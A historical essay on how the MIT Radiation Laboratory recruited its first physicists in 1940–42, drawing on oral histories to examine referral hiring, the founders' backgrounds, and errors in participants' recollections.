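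In AIP's *Norman Ramsey* (1978), Ramsey said he was "somewhat drafted" to work on radar after about six weeks at the University of Illinois. He had spent a year at the Carnegie Institution after his doctorate and could have stayed for another, but he got married that summer, and nobody turned down a university job during the Depression. Illinois paid him about $2,700 a year, at one rank below instructor. He and his wife Elinor had bought furniture and expected to spend their lives there.

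According to the American Philosophical Society's memoir of Ramsey (2017), Rabi recruited him. The Ramseys had not finished unpacking when they moved again, for a job he thought would last three months. He stayed on leave from Illinois until 1943, when Columbia offered him a position and promptly gave him leave as well.

Ramsey is a clear early example of a referral hire, someone who joined because a member of the staff proposed or vouched for him. Jerrold Zacharias, who taught at Hunter College and did research with Rabi at Columbia, also came through Rabi. Lawrence did not need to know either man well, because once Rabi had joined, Lawrence could draw on the people Rabi trusted.

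| Recruit | Who asked, and the tie | Expected stay | Actual stay | Work left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | Lawrence, who had helped with Harvard's cyclotron, then Compton, whom he knew from Princeton | A short spell, then radar work at Harvard | Until 1943 | Teaching at Harvard |
| McMillan | Lawrence, his supervisor since 1932 | A few months, which he doubted | November 1940 to August 1941, then other war work | Search for element 94, beryllium, the 184-inch cyclotron |
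| Alvarez | Lawrence, his chief at Berkeley since 1936 | Part-time | Until 1943 | Neutrino experiment, teaching |
| Rabi | Unclear | Unclear | Through the war | Molecular beam research at Columbia |
| Ramsey | Rabi, his research supervisor at Columbia | Three months | Until about 1943, the last part in Washington | A new post at Illinois |

How much recruits knew before they agreed seems to have depended on who asked them. Lawrence told Bainbridge about radar, apparently before anyone had cleared Bainbridge, while Compton would not say over the telephone what a train journey was for. A month later, the guests at the Algonquin Club had to sign secrecy agreements first.

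The recruits mentioned pay only when describing the time after they arrived. Bainbridge remembered that Wheeler Loomis made sure people had decent salaries, and that the staff soon had many more cars and, some months later, many more babies. But Loomis did not arrive until January 1941, so the salaries he arranged cannot have attracted the first thirty recruits. Being able to take leave from a permanent job probably mattered more, since a young physicist who resigned in 1940 could not count on finding another permanent job.

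### Why they went

In these interviews, the recruits seldom give reasons for their decision unless asked, and none describes agonizing over it. Some of their motives have to be inferred from what they did.

Loyalty to Lawrence is one of these. In the summer of 1941 he told McMillan that a new laboratory in San Diego needed help with underwater sound, and McMillan left MIT soon afterwards. McMillan had married Elsie, the sister of Lawrence's wife, that June.

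Milton White, who worked at the Radiation Laboratory from 1940 to 1945, had similar reasons to feel grateful. In AIP's *Interview of Milton White* (1972), he described his doctoral research on one of Lawrence's small cyclotrons, where he wanted to fire protons at other protons to see how they scattered. Leonard Loeb, a Berkeley professor, asked why he should bother, since he would surely find only the ordinary electrical repulsion. Lawrence said "Sure" right away. He later arranged the fellowship that took White to Princeton, where White set up a cyclotron. White also remembered Lawrence summoning the whole group when a machine failed and sometimes berating them. Lawrence's help and temper might have made it hard for former students to refuse him, though McMillan never spoke of owing him anything.

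Bainbridge talked most directly about the war. When his interviewer asked whether he had expected the United States to join it, he said America could not let England be overrun, because America would be next. He had worked in England and had friends there, which may have made him quicker to worry than a physicist in California.

A nuclear physicist who wanted to help could also have thought about a uranium bomb. Alvarez said that everyone he knew of believed a chain reaction needed slow neutrons, and that slow neutrons could not spread it fast enough to cause an explosion. On that view, radar was the better use of their time. But McMillan, who went to MIT with Alvarez, was apparently an exception. He told AIP that he and Abelson had known their discovery of neptunium had military implications, and that people connected with national planning criticized them for publishing it.

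The work itself was interesting, as Bainbridge's excitement at the Naval Research Laboratory shows. McMillan liked field testing, partly because it got him outdoors, and thought MIT had the same high spirits as the Berkeley laboratory. He could hardly have known this before he went, so it better explains why he enjoyed the job than why he took it.

Alvarez had a more general theory that physicists follow colleagues they respect into a new field. The best move first, he said, and draw in the next best, who draw in the third best. Someone who has played on the "first team" does not want to be left behind with the reserves. He said this had happened to him at MIT and again at Los Alamos.

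The appeal of being on the first team explains well why people stayed and why later recruits came. It explains less well why the earliest ones joined, because there was no first team at MIT when Lawrence approached them. They had to believe that other good people would come. Lawrence could persuade them of this because he was asking the others himself, and at the luncheon in Boston about two dozen of them could see who else was interested.

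### Mistakes in the accounts

The American Philosophical Society states that Rabi moved to Cambridge in September 1940 to help organize the laboratory and that the Ramseys followed in October. The September date cannot be right, since the Microwave Committee did not choose MIT until 18 October. When Ramsey spoke to AIP, he was unsure whether he had moved in October or November, but he was sure he had spent Thanksgiving in the Boston area. Early November fits both that and his memory of leaving Illinois about six weeks into the job.

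Alvarez warned AIP that his dates for the period just before the war were generally good to "plus or minus one year". He could not say whether the NDRC existed when the British mission came, and thought the meeting at Tuxedo Park might have led to its creation. Bainbridge correctly dated the NDRC's founding to June 1940, but he believed it had no hint of microwave radar until the British arrived. In fact, the Microwave Committee had been studying it all summer, and Loomis had already built a set.

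Several of these mistakes make the arrival of the British seem more of a turning point than it was. Alvarez remembered the best earlier microwave sources as producing microwatts, but the klystron produced about a watt. He also said that Lawrence took no interest in war research until he met the British mission. Yet by Alvarez's account, Lawrence had gone to the Mare Island naval yard, probably that spring, to offer the Navy radioactive sodium for inspecting metal castings. The officer in charge had never heard of Lawrence and already had ten grams of radium in a lead box. Alvarez thought this persuaded Lawrence that the military could manage without him. That may be true, but Lawrence had joined the Microwave Committee before the magnetron reached America.

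Interviewers can also shape a memory. Charles Weiner, who interviewed both McMillan and Alvarez, first mentioned "a few months", and McMillan replied that this was what Lawrence had said. McMillan's doubts were his own, but by 1972 he had known for decades that they were justified. He and Alvarez went together at Lawrence's request. Their accounts can be reconciled if Lawrence meant a few months at MIT followed by part-time work from Berkeley; otherwise, one of them had the terms wrong.

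Transcription also adds mistakes. In the transcript, Bainbridge recalls watching aircraft come in to "Boeing Field", which is in Seattle, but he must have said Bolling Field, which is next to the Naval Research Laboratory.

The broad outline of the recruits' accounts is more reliable than the dates. McMillan could not remember who his supervisor at MIT was, but he had a log of his test flights and Seaborg's letters about element 94. People are also unlikely to forget who asked them to leave home, or what they were working on then. Their reasons for joining are harder to trust, because nobody asked about them until the war was won and radar was famous for its part in it.

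Some of the physicists also told their stories several times. *Reminiscences of Norman Ramsey* (Ramsey, 1960) runs to 358 pages and dates from only twenty years after the events. Ramsey spoke to AIP in 1978 and again to historians in 1991. Agreement between his accounts shows that his story was stable, which is weaker evidence of what happened than agreement between two people.

### People who refused and people nobody asked

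Almost everyone who left an account of being asked had agreed to join. The IEEE History Center's *MIT Radiation Laboratory oral history collection* (1991), made for the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary, has about 40 interviews, roughly one for every hundred people on the staff at the end of the war. It covers people who worked there and were still alive half a century later, so it leaves out Rabi, Alvarez and Zacharias, who had died. The older interviews over-represent famous recruits. Of the five recruits in the table, all but Bainbridge won Nobel Prizes.

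Accounts of refusals are therefore scarce. Condon, whom Compton called out of the conference, stayed at Westinghouse, and his story survives because he became prominent for other reasons. Another account comes from Wisconsin, where Lawrence recruited Ray Herb, who built electrostatic generators. In *Oral-History:Ragnar Rollefson*, held by ETHW, an online archive of engineering history, Rollefson recalled that Herb soon asked him to come too. Rollefson's university president said no, telling him that MIT already had too many physicists.

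Rollefson eventually joined. So did Russell O'Neal, who recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History:Russell D. O'Neal* that he turned Wheeler Loomis down in 1942 because the work was not nuclear physics, slept badly, and accepted the next morning. These three accounts are too few to estimate how often people refused in 1940, but they suggest that an employer could be as much of an obstacle as the physicist's own doubts. Ramsey had an easier time at Illinois, where Loomis headed his department.

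Physicists whom nobody asked are harder still to trace. Some were at Berkeley, finishing work the recruits had left, and Seaborg benefited greatly from this. Others had never been close to Lawrence's circle. Alvarez told AIP about able people whom the Depression had stranded in small colleges or routine company jobs. One of them, Andy Longacre, was teaching at Exeter, a preparatory school, because it offered good pay and pleasant housing. Hardly anyone knew how good he was except a few graduate school classmates.

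Alvarez had known Longacre at Chicago and got him into the laboratory, where Longacre became, in Alvarez's opinion, one of the best people in radar. Alvarez also brought in several other friends from Chicago, including one who had been teaching at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina. These people had been available all along, but no one thought of them until an old classmate was on the staff. Many did so well that they left for good jobs in universities or industry.

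## Who the first staff were and what they were chosen for

Lee DuBridge, the laboratory's first director, said in Sullivan's *Interview with Lee A. DuBridge* (1983) that "the original group was all nuclear physicists" and that most of the thirty or so came from places with cyclotrons. He had helped choose them, but he was speaking more than forty years later, so his description is worth checking against the names of the people hired.

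Names of the first staff are scarce. Guerlac, the laboratory's historian, did not see the recruiting; he worked there from 1943 to 1946, according to the American Institute of Physics' catalogue entry for his draft, *History of radar in World War II, 1947*. Another of the institute's entries, *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991*, mentions lists of personnel, but those records begin in 1941, and even a list from that spring would mix the founders with people who came after them.

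It is also hard to say who counts as a founder. Condon walked round Walden Pond with the first arrivals but stayed at Westinghouse. In ETHW's *Oral-History:Gerald F. Tape*, a colleague of Robert Bacher at Cornell recalled that Bacher visited the laboratory around Christmas 1940 and decided to join, so he probably started in 1941. Hardly anyone except physicists worked there yet. According to *Lee A. DuBridge*, an online biography, the rest of the staff in mid-December were three guards, two stockroom men and a secretary.

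The table lists nine founders for whom there is evidence both of arrival in 1940 and of earlier research.

| Founder | Came from | Earlier work | Tie to a recruiter | First work at MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee DuBridge | Rochester | Built a cyclotron | Lawrence had urged him to build it | Director |
| Kenneth Bainbridge | Harvard | Led the building of a cyclotron | Lawrence had sent him drawings; Compton knew him from Princeton | Finding rooms |
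| Edwin McMillan | Berkeley | Cyclotrons, new elements | On Lawrence's staff | Microwave tubes, then an antenna switch |
| Luis Alvarez | Berkeley | Cyclotrons, neutrino experiment | On Lawrence's staff | Unclear |
| Milton White | Princeton | Set up a cyclotron | Lawrence's former student | Unclear |
| Isidor Rabi | Columbia | Molecular beams | DuBridge sounded him out at a seminar in Indiana | Unclear; his group was improving magnetrons by July 1941 |
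| Jerrold Zacharias | Hunter College and Columbia | Molecular beams | Rabi's colleague | Unclear |
| Norman Ramsey | Illinois | Molecular beams | Rabi's former student | Unclear |
| James Lawson | Michigan | Radioactive isotopes, amateur radio | Unclear | Transmission lines and an antenna switch |

Five of the nine had built or run cyclotrons, and Lawson probably had too. He took his doctorate at Michigan, which had one of the early cyclotrons, and in 1939 and 1940 he published papers in the *Physical Review* on radioactive copper, europium and indium, the kind of material cyclotrons produced. Three of the nine had worked or studied at Berkeley, and DuBridge and Bainbridge had built their cyclotrons with Lawrence's encouragement or help.

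Because about twenty-one of the thirty founders remain unclassified, the share with cyclotron experience could be anywhere from a sixth to nine-tenths, and the share who had been at Berkeley could be anywhere from a tenth to four-fifths. If Alvarez was right that Lawrence took only two people from his own staff, the others who had been there would have to be former students and visitors who had moved elsewhere, like White.

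If DuBridge was right that most of the group came from cyclotron laboratories, at least sixteen of the thirty did, including at least ten who are missing from the table. This is plausible because the nine people in the table are mostly those who became famous. Rabi's circle was unusually successful, so it probably makes up a larger share of the table than it did of the laboratory.

DuBridge's broader description fits the staff better. All nine, including Rabi, Zacharias and Ramsey, who did not use cyclotrons, had studied atomic nuclei. The description also fits two other people Lawrence approached, though it is unclear whether they had started work by the end of December. Ray Herb built electrostatic generators at Wisconsin. Louis Turner of Princeton, whom Lawrence and DuBridge went to see together, had published a long review of research on uranium fission that January.

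### What Lawrence and DuBridge were looking for

No written list of requirements seems to survive, and Lawrence may never have made one. DuBridge's answers to Sullivan are the nearest substitute. He said Lawrence and Loomis thought microwaves would suit cyclotron physicists because of "their high frequency experience". When Sullivan remarked that this was a very narrow part of physics, DuBridge agreed and gave another reason, that "they were our friends". He called them the "Cyclotron Club".

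He gave these two answers within about two minutes, and either would have led Lawrence to much the same people. A typical cyclotron builder knew something about oscillators, made his own apparatus, worked in a crew, had a university job and knew Lawrence. The choice of a founder with all of these qualities doesn't show which one Lawrence cared about. Rabi's group and Lawson are more informative because they lacked some of them.

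High-frequency experience is a weaker explanation for the choice of staff than it sounds. According to Bainbridge's interview with AIP, he designed the magnet for the Harvard cyclotron after testing a one-tenth-scale model. Lou Fussell, whose doctorate was in electrical engineering, worked on the oscillator with Roger Hickman. Hickman also found the power supply, a unit giving about 20,000 volts at two amperes. He had worked on it during the First World War for a project to steer torpedoes by radio. Bainbridge, whom Lawrence recruited during a walk round Harvard Yard, may therefore not have been the person at Harvard with the most relevant radio experience.

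Bainbridge knew something about radio, having spent a graduate year in electrical engineering at MIT. He lived close enough to the cyclotron to pick up its signal at home on a receiver tuned to ten megacycles, and when the frequency wandered he could guess what had gone wrong. But ten-centimetre radar uses a frequency 300 times higher, at which a few centimetres of ordinary wire can act as an antenna, so a circuit that works well in a cyclotron would leak most of its signal.

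Some of what they had learned about controlling cyclotrons did apply to radar. Bainbridge's first graduate student, Edward Purcell, built a device that kept the cyclotron in tune automatically by comparing the phase of the oscillations and adjusting the oscillator whenever the magnetic field drifted. A radar receiver has to stay in tune with its transmitter in much the same way, and Purcell later worked at the Radiation Laboratory.

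Rabi's group also had high-frequency experience, though their work needed little power but a good deal of precision. In the late 1930s they began passing their molecular beams through a magnetic field that oscillated at radio frequency, and tuned it until the nuclei flipped over. If Lawrence and DuBridge wanted people who could handle oscillating fields, all three of Rabi's group qualified.

Skill in building apparatus describes the founders better than any particular radio technique does. The Harvard cyclotron cost about $55,000, and nineteen people eventually worked on it, making parts in the workshop and begging manufacturers for special prices. McMillan gave an independent opinion of it in 1942, when he toured the country's cyclotrons to find one to move to Los Alamos and recommended Harvard's as the best choice. Seidel quotes his recollection that some of the cyclotrons were "pretty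 junky" and might never go back together once taken apart.

University physicists in the 1930s could rarely buy complete instruments, so nearly all experimenters built their own apparatus. Experience building apparatus was therefore a good reason to prefer experimental physicists in general, but it was little help in choosing among them. None of the nine was primarily a theorist, although theory was one of the laboratory's first seven sections and Condon, a theorist, was invited.

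Lawrence might also have wanted people who could work in a team, though experience of cooperative work at a large machine was probably not a firm requirement. Seidel credits him with organizing physicists at Berkeley to run machines cooperatively while they kept up their own research, and says they were used to long days. McMillan, Alvarez and White had all worked this way. Rabi had not, at least on anything like the same scale, and he disliked big projects, but he became an associate director and ran the research division.

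Nobody seems to have hired the founders for particular jobs. According to Buderi, Rabi recalled that they "chose up just like a baseball team" when they divided the work in November. McMillan went from tubes to switches to aircraft in a few months. People who could move between jobs like this were more useful than specialists, since nobody yet knew which parts of the radar set would cause trouble.

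### Free to come and easy to trust

DuBridge also said that Lawrence and Loomis had learned from the British, who staffed their radar laboratory with university physicists who "weren't doing anything then except physics". The physicists' availability is an underrated reason for choosing them. In the autumn of 1940, nuclear physics had no obvious military use apart from a possible uranium bomb. The transcript quotes DuBridge as saying that he and his friends "saw at that time, wartime application under nuclear physics", but his next sentence, about how attractive it was to do something useful, makes sense only if he said they saw no application.

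All nine founders came from universities, and DuBridge said that the key staff "had all been borrowed" from them. A university that lent a physicist lost a teacher in the middle of term, but few of its other plans depended on him, whereas the companies needed their engineers. Lawrence could therefore get nuclear physicists because their universities could spare them, which had little to do with whether they were better than engineers at radar.

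The people Lawrence wanted were not always available, though. Rollefson's president at Wisconsin refused to release him, and Condon's employer was reluctant. Availability did more to limit which candidates Lawrence could recruit than to determine whom he considered.

Whether Lawrence chose people for their discretion is almost impossible to test, because there is no record of him rejecting anyone as a gossip. McMillan, one of the founders, had arguably been indiscreet already. He later told AIP that he had discussed his spring 1940 work on neptunium with anybody who was interested, and that he and Abelson "were not in the least secretive". Their publication drew criticism, but Lawrence still asked McMillan to join a secret laboratory a few months later. He evidently thought that a physicist who talked freely about open research would keep quiet when told to.

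Security clearance depended on loyalty rather than discretion, and Compton, Bush and Conant judged loyalty by personal acquaintance. Eight of the nine founders had a documented tie to a recruiter or another founder. The accounts of Lawson, the ninth, don't record who suggested him. Apart from a university job and a background in experimental nuclear physics, such a tie is the only quality on the usual list that nearly all nine can be shown to have shared.

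Lawrence could hire friends and still choose for ability, because he had seen McMillan, Alvarez and White at work for years and could judge them far better than an interviewer could in an afternoon. DuBridge's technical and personal reasons overlap here, since Lawrence learned how good these men were by knowing them personally. But that knowledge gave him no way to compare them with equally able people he did not know.

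### The rooftop tests and James Lawson

The founders set themselves a deadline of early January 1941 to get a complete radar set working with the British magnetron. They put the transmitting and receiving antennas at opposite ends of the roof of Building 6, with a wire screen between them. They switched on the set on 4 January, two days ahead of schedule and less than eight weeks after their first group meeting, and within minutes saw echoes from the Boston skyline across the Charles River.

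Two antennas would not fit in the nose of a night fighter. One antenna could in principle both transmit and receive, because the set did these at different times, but it would then be connected to both the transmitter and the receiver. The transmitter put out kilowatts, and a fraction of the outgoing pulse would burn out the receiver's first component, a small crystal detector chosen for its sensitivity to extremely weak echoes.

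The set needed a switch that would cut off the receiver during each pulse and reconnect it before the echo came back. No mechanical switch was fast enough, because the echo from an aircraft a mile ahead returns in about eleven microseconds. A night fighter has to follow its target in to short range, so a switch that took twenty microseconds to recover would make the radar lose the target just when the pilot needed it most.

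McMillan tried to solve this problem and failed. Lawson, who was about twenty-five, solved it temporarily by putting a klystron between the antenna and the crystal, as Guerlac describes. The klystron amplified the weak echoes and shielded the crystal from the strong outgoing pulse. On 10 January the set worked with a single dish, and DuBridge telegraphed Washington that they had "succeeded with one eye".

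Hackaday dates the success with a single antenna to February, when the set tracked aircraft. Both dates could be right, since a building is a much easier target than an aircraft, and the team would have got some echo through a single antenna before it could track aircraft.

In March, Lawson replaced the klystron with a simpler device, a gas-filled metal cavity that resonated at the radar's frequency and had a narrow gap in the middle. The transmitted pulse was strong enough to make a spark jump the gap, which shorted the cavity and kept the pulse out of the receiver. When the pulse ended, the spark went out and the faint echo could pass through. The pulse itself operated the switch, so nobody had to time it. The laboratory installed one in its test bomber around the beginning of April, and by the middle of the month the aircraft could detect ships fifteen miles away.

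Lawson also improved the coaxial cable that carried microwaves between the antenna and the rest of the set. Small polystyrene beads held the cable's inner wire in place, and each bead reflected a little of the signal. Earlier designers had spaced the beads at regular fractions of the wavelength, which worked well at one frequency and badly at others. Lawson varied the spacing according to a formula, which made the cable much less sensitive to changes in frequency.

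Alvarez later said that if the laboratory had paid people according to their contributions to the first microwave radar, Lawson would have earned more than half the monthly payroll. Buderi and Guerlac both connect his success with amateur radio. Lawson had held call signs since he was a student in Kansas, and few of the other founders had a similar background.

On paper he looked a lot like the other nuclear physicists, though he is usually treated as the exception. He had a new doctorate from a university with a cyclotron, and his published research was on radioactivity. A recruiter would not have learned about his hobby from his list of papers. Somebody may have known about it and asked for him for that reason (Lawrence had been a keen radio amateur himself), but there is no evidence of this. It is at least as likely that the laboratory hired him as another young nuclear physicist and was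 lucky that he had the hobby.

If so, Lawson's case counts against the theory that cyclotron work prepared people for radar. One of Lawrence's best men from Berkeley made no progress on the first really hard problem, and Lawson, who had taught himself practical radio in his spare time, solved it. This is a single case, and other founders solved other problems, but it suggests that the laboratory could have used a few more people like him.

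### Physicists or radio engineers?

Hardly any of the founding staff knew radar in November 1940. The Navy already had working sets on ships, at longer wavelengths, Bell Telephone Laboratories had a tube that gave roughly two kilowatts at forty centimetres, and MIT had its own microwave staff. The recruits had to learn things that people in these groups already knew.

Much of what radio engineers knew did not apply at ten centimetres. Hackaday points out that they had design tools and components for wavelengths of a metre or more, which is why the working radar sets of 1940 used those wavelengths. The Army had already tried microwaves under Major William Blair of the Signal Corps, who believed in them early on. His laboratory at Fort Monmouth detected ships at 3,000 feet and vehicles at 250 feet, but these ranges were too short to be useful. By 1936 the laboratory had reached a dead end with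 microwaves and adopted the Navy's methods.

The Army's failure is only limited evidence in favour of physicists, because Blair's engineers did not have the magnetron. Nobody could have built a useful ten-centimetre radar with the tubes of 1936. The failure does show that long experience with radio had given the Army no great lead in microwaves by 1940, so a beginner had less to catch up on than at longer wavelengths. Stewart thought that microwave work depended heavily on young scientists because older ones often lacked training in the new techniques.

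The January tests are good evidence that nuclear physicists could learn radar quickly, but poor evidence that engineers would have been slower, because no team of engineers had the same chance. The founders started with a magnetron that already worked, advice from Bowen, who had years of experience with airborne radar, and components from the companies on the Microwave Committee. A team of engineers with the same help might also have detected the Boston skyline by January.

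A comparison with the British in July 1941 shows more clearly where the physicists were weak. Lawson, Ramsey and three colleagues took an American set to Swanage, on the south coast of England, and tested it beside a British one. The two sets performed about equally well overall. The American transmitter was much more powerful, thanks to an improved magnetron from Rabi's group, but the British receiver could detect much fainter signals.

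When the visitors connected a borrowed British receiver to their own transmitter, it picked up aircraft at three times the previous range. Echo strength falls with the fourth power of range, so tripling the range by boosting the transmitter alone would have taken about eighty-one times the power. The Americans had abandoned crystal detectors after some partly burned out, and had been using a far less sensitive vacuum tube. They went back to crystals after the visit.

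This was a serious mistake. A comparison with the British team suggests that it had more to do with the Americans' late start than with their choice of physicists who had no experience of receivers. Philip Dee, who led the British team, had also been a nuclear physicist, but the British had worked on the problem for longer and found a better crystal.

Engineering became a problem when the laboratory's designs went to factories. According to Stewart, a manufacturer could copy a prototype exactly and still produce a set that did not work properly, so production models often needed extensive redesign. The NDRC had partly foreseen this. DuBridge told Sullivan that the plan, almost from the beginning, was for his staff to develop the first airborne sets and then hand them over to Bell Telephone Laboratories for manufacture. Some of his staff spent a good deal of time at Bell explaining how the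 equipment worked. The founders could manage with little knowledge of production because the companies had kept their production engineers.

DuBridge did not insist that physicists were better than engineers. Frederick Terman, an electrical engineer from Stanford, recruited fellow engineers he was friends with to a separate laboratory for jamming enemy radar. DuBridge thought they were somewhat more practical in outlook than his physicists, and said that swapping the two groups "might have been equally successful but just a little different flavor". His view carries some weight because he had every reason to defend the staff he had chosen.

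The best argument for choosing physicists is therefore that they were good enough and Lawrence could recruit them quickly. He knew few engineers, and industry had a stronger claim on them. A few experienced radio people among the first thirty would probably have saved the laboratory some trouble, particularly with receivers and switches, but replacing the physicists altogether would have been risky and had no clear advantage.

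### People outside the circle

Engineers were the largest group that Lawrence's approach passed over. None of the nine founders had been working as an engineer, though Bainbridge had some engineering training. Guerlac later called the laboratory "a physicist's world, run for, and as completely as possible by, physicists". The choice of the first staff made this likely, since they divided up the work and decided what help they needed.

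Even in Lawrence's own laboratory, most people stayed behind. A photograph printed with Winfield Salisbury's memoir in *The Lawrence Years* shows eight men with the newly finished 60-inch cyclotron at Berkeley. Alvarez and McMillan, the two Lawrence sent to MIT in 1940, are sitting on top. The others include Cooksey, the instrument maker, and Salisbury, a radio engineer. Lawrence still had a giant cyclotron to build, so he may have kept the people he needed. If he did, MIT got the best of those he was willing to spare, who were not necessarily the best people for radar.

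All nine founders were men. Few women held posts in American physics departments in 1940, and fewer worked on accelerators, so a search limited to cyclotron laboratories would have found hardly any. Bainbridge told AIP that he taught atomic and nuclear physics to women as well, repeating his Harvard lecture the same day at Radcliffe, the women's college next door. His interviewer, Katherine Sopka, recalled that Radcliffe did not offer all the courses that Harvard did. The women in Bainbridge's class would have found it harder to become the kind of physicist Lawrence looked for, and there is no sign that anyone considered them in the autumn of 1940.

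There is even less evidence about recent immigrants. Two of the ablest nuclear physicists in the network had recently left Fascist Italy. Emilio Segrè was at Berkeley, where he had analysed some of McMillan's uranium samples, and Enrico Fermi was at Columbia. Fermi had lectured at Berkeley, and McMillan told AIP that he got to know Fermi very well. Neither Segrè nor Fermi appears among the known founders, but this does not prove that anyone excluded them. Fermi was busy with chain reactions, and Lawrence left most of his American-born staff at Berkeley along with Segrè.

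Clearance by long acquaintance would nevertheless have worked against somebody who had stepped off a boat in 1939, however well he understood cyclotrons.

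## How the first staff shaped later hiring

The founders soon became a small minority. According to Guerlac, the laboratory grew from about 20 scientists in November 1940 to a peak of 3,897 employees in August 1945. Of these, 1,189 were scientists and engineers. The rest, 1,301 men and 1,407 women, included technicians, mechanics, draftsmen and secretaries. In all, 6,215 people worked there at some time during the war.

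If all thirty founders had stayed until 1945, they would have made up about one in forty of the scientific staff. They could still have had a large influence by recruiting people who then recruited others, or by holding senior posts. Sociologists use the word imprinting for the lasting effect of an organization's first members and conditions on its later make-up and habits. The laboratory kept hiring many physicists, but this alone is weak evidence of imprinting, because it might have hired them no matter who founded it.

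### Wheeler Loomis's work

Wheeler Loomis, the associate director, took charge of personnel and administration in January 1941. The laboratory had already taken Ramsey from Loomis's department at Illinois. *Francis Wheeler Loomis*, a memoir by Seitz, a physicist whom Loomis later hired, describes a "plea" from DuBridge for Loomis to help run the laboratory.

Loomis was 51. He studied molecular spectra, and did some of this research with Robert Wood, Alfred Loomis's old friend. He had moved to Illinois at the end of the 1920s and, by Seitz's account, had assembled a distinguished group of young physicists there by 1939, despite the Depression and partly because of it. Recruiting people to Urbana, which Seitz calls "centrally isolated", probably helped prepare him to recruit physicists for a job he could not describe to them.

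Buderi quotes a member of the laboratory on how DuBridge and Loomis divided their duties: "DuBridge said 'Yes.' Loomis said 'No.'" Seitz remembers Loomis as warmer, and says he and DuBridge earned the staff's respect by attending to the personal and professional needs of people of every rank. Both descriptions could be accurate, but neither shows how Loomis decided whom to hire.

Russell O'Neal, the young Illinois physicist who turned Loomis down and then changed his mind overnight, gives the best account of how Loomis recruited. In his interview for ETHW, O'Neal recalled that Loomis came back to the department in the spring of 1942 and spoke to a group of physicists, but could not mention radar. When O'Neal said he cared only about nuclear physics, Loomis offered to find him a job in it, probably at Chicago, but said he would rather have him at MIT. Loomis was evidently placing physicists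 at more than one laboratory.

About half a dozen people who had finished their doctorates the year before went to MIT, along with two or three who had just finished master's degrees. Loomis had made his offer to anyone interested, but his audience came from the department he had headed for more than ten years. He would have known many of them already, or could have asked someone who did.

It is unclear how he checked strangers. Five former staff members described joining in 1941 or 1942, and none mentioned a test or a formal interview. The main check on scientists was probably the opinion of the person who proposed them. Security clearance must have become more formal, since Compton, Bush and Conant could not have vouched personally for hundreds of new PhDs.

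The laboratory tied the salaries of people on academic leave to what their universities had paid them, but it had to offer more to recruits from industry. A young instructor could earn much less than an engineer doing similar work. Guerlac reports that administrators came to fear the gap would hurt morale, and that a new scheme in 1942 allowed selective merit raises. The original rule would also have made university physicists cheaper than engineers, which gave the laboratory another reason to keep hiring physicists.

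Universities found it harder to keep their staff once the United States entered the war. Wisconsin's president had refused to let Ragnar Rollefson go. Rollefson told ETHW that when his colleague Ray Herb asked him again after Pearl Harbor, he went without consulting the president. In the National Radio Astronomy Observatory's *Interview with Harold "Doc" Irving Ewen*, a former Amherst student remembered pressure on the college's faculty to work at MIT. Amherst lost John Hall, who later worked at the Kitt Peak observatory. Loomis also recruited from his own university, Illinois, where defence projects took about two-thirds of the physicists he had hired in the 1930s.

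### From Bacher to Tape

Gerald Tape is the best-documented referral hire from this period. In 1939, with a new doctorate in nuclear physics from Michigan, he joined the small cyclotron group that Robert Bacher led at Cornell. He described the next two years in his ETHW interview.

DuBridge knew Bacher, a well-known physicist. Bacher visited the Radiation Laboratory around Christmas 1940 and decided to join. Tape, who worked under him, learned only that he had gone to a laboratory at MIT. Bacher returned to Cornell several times to keep up with the research his group was continuing there.

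At Christmas 1941, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, Bacher told Tape that the war would be "a long haul" and would probably pull the group apart. He recommended that Tape join him at the Radiation Laboratory. Tape said he knew nothing about what went on there, and Bacher replied that this was all right because Tape would find it interesting. Tape agreed and left by the beginning of February.

Tape learned what the laboratory did only on his first day. He joined Bacher's area, which worked on indicators, the displays that show radar echoes to an operator. He had no particular knowledge of electronics, but his job for the first few months hardly required it. Generals and admirals did not understand what radar could do, so Tape and others wrote a four-page illustrated description of every American set in use, in production or being designed. They made a few copies by hand.

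Bacher needed people, and he had worked with Tape for more than a year before leaving Cornell. Tape trusted him enough to accept a job he had been told almost nothing about, in a field that was new to him. He would not have had that reason to answer an equally vague advertisement. Bacher could also judge Tape's ability from their work together, without asking him about radar.

Tape's next project also came through Bacher. A ship's radar cannot detect targets far beyond the horizon, so Tape's small team put a radar in an aircraft at 10,000 feet and transmitted its picture to a station on the ground. The method worked, but the Navy said its ships had no room for the equipment. In 1944 the Navy asked for something very similar, and Rollefson, whom Herb had brought from Wisconsin, took charge of developing it. Neither man had known anything about radar before a colleague recruited him, and both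 did well at it. These two cases don't show how many referral hires did badly, because people who did badly rarely record interviews about it.

Bacher had agreed by January 1943 to move to Los Alamos, according to the Nuclear Museum. Most of the other members of his group also went to the atomic bomb project.

### Five accounts of joining

A few interviews recorded for the laboratory's fiftieth anniversary give a rough idea of how common Tape's route was. Tape, O'Neal, Rollefson and Louis Moose, an electrical engineer, gave interviews in Boston in June 1991, and Guyford Stever, a physicist, gave his in 1993.

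Louis F. Moose took his degree at Berkeley in 1940 and stayed on as a teaching assistant. In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* (1991), he said that his professor, Lauriston Marshall, had gone to the Radiation Laboratory and arranged for him to come. Moose thought Marshall chose him because they got on well and his grades were good. He had specialized in power distribution rather than communications. When he arrived in May 1941, he met Wheeler Loomis and joined the magnetron group, probably because he knew about high voltages.

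Stever studied cosmic rays at the California Institute of Technology. His thesis adviser, Victor Neher, left for MIT before Stever finished, and another physicist had to take over as his adviser. In the IEEE History Center's *Oral-History:H. Guyford Stever* (1993), Stever said he gave up a chance to teach at Stanford because he wanted to do war work. He did not say whether Neher or anyone else had invited him. He started at the laboratory in June 1941, according to the American Institute of Physics, and later worked with Neher on very small microwave tubes.

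| Person | Joined | Earlier work | How he came | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moose | May 1941 | Electrical engineering, Berkeley | His professor, Marshall, arranged it | Teacher |
| Stever | June 1941 | Cosmic rays, Caltech | Followed his thesis adviser; no invitation mentioned | Own application or teacher |
| Rollefson | Early 1942 | Molecular physics, Wisconsin | Herb, a colleague, asked him twice | Colleague |
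| Tape | By February 1942 | Nuclear physics, Cornell | Bacher, his research chief, asked him | Colleague |
| O'Neal | 1942 | Nuclear physics, Illinois | Loomis's recruiting visit | Formal channel, through his former head of department |

Three of the five came through a teacher or colleague, and one through a formal channel. Stever is the only one who might have applied on his own. A looser classification would put all five in the first group, because each already had a teacher, colleague or department head at the laboratory when he arrived.

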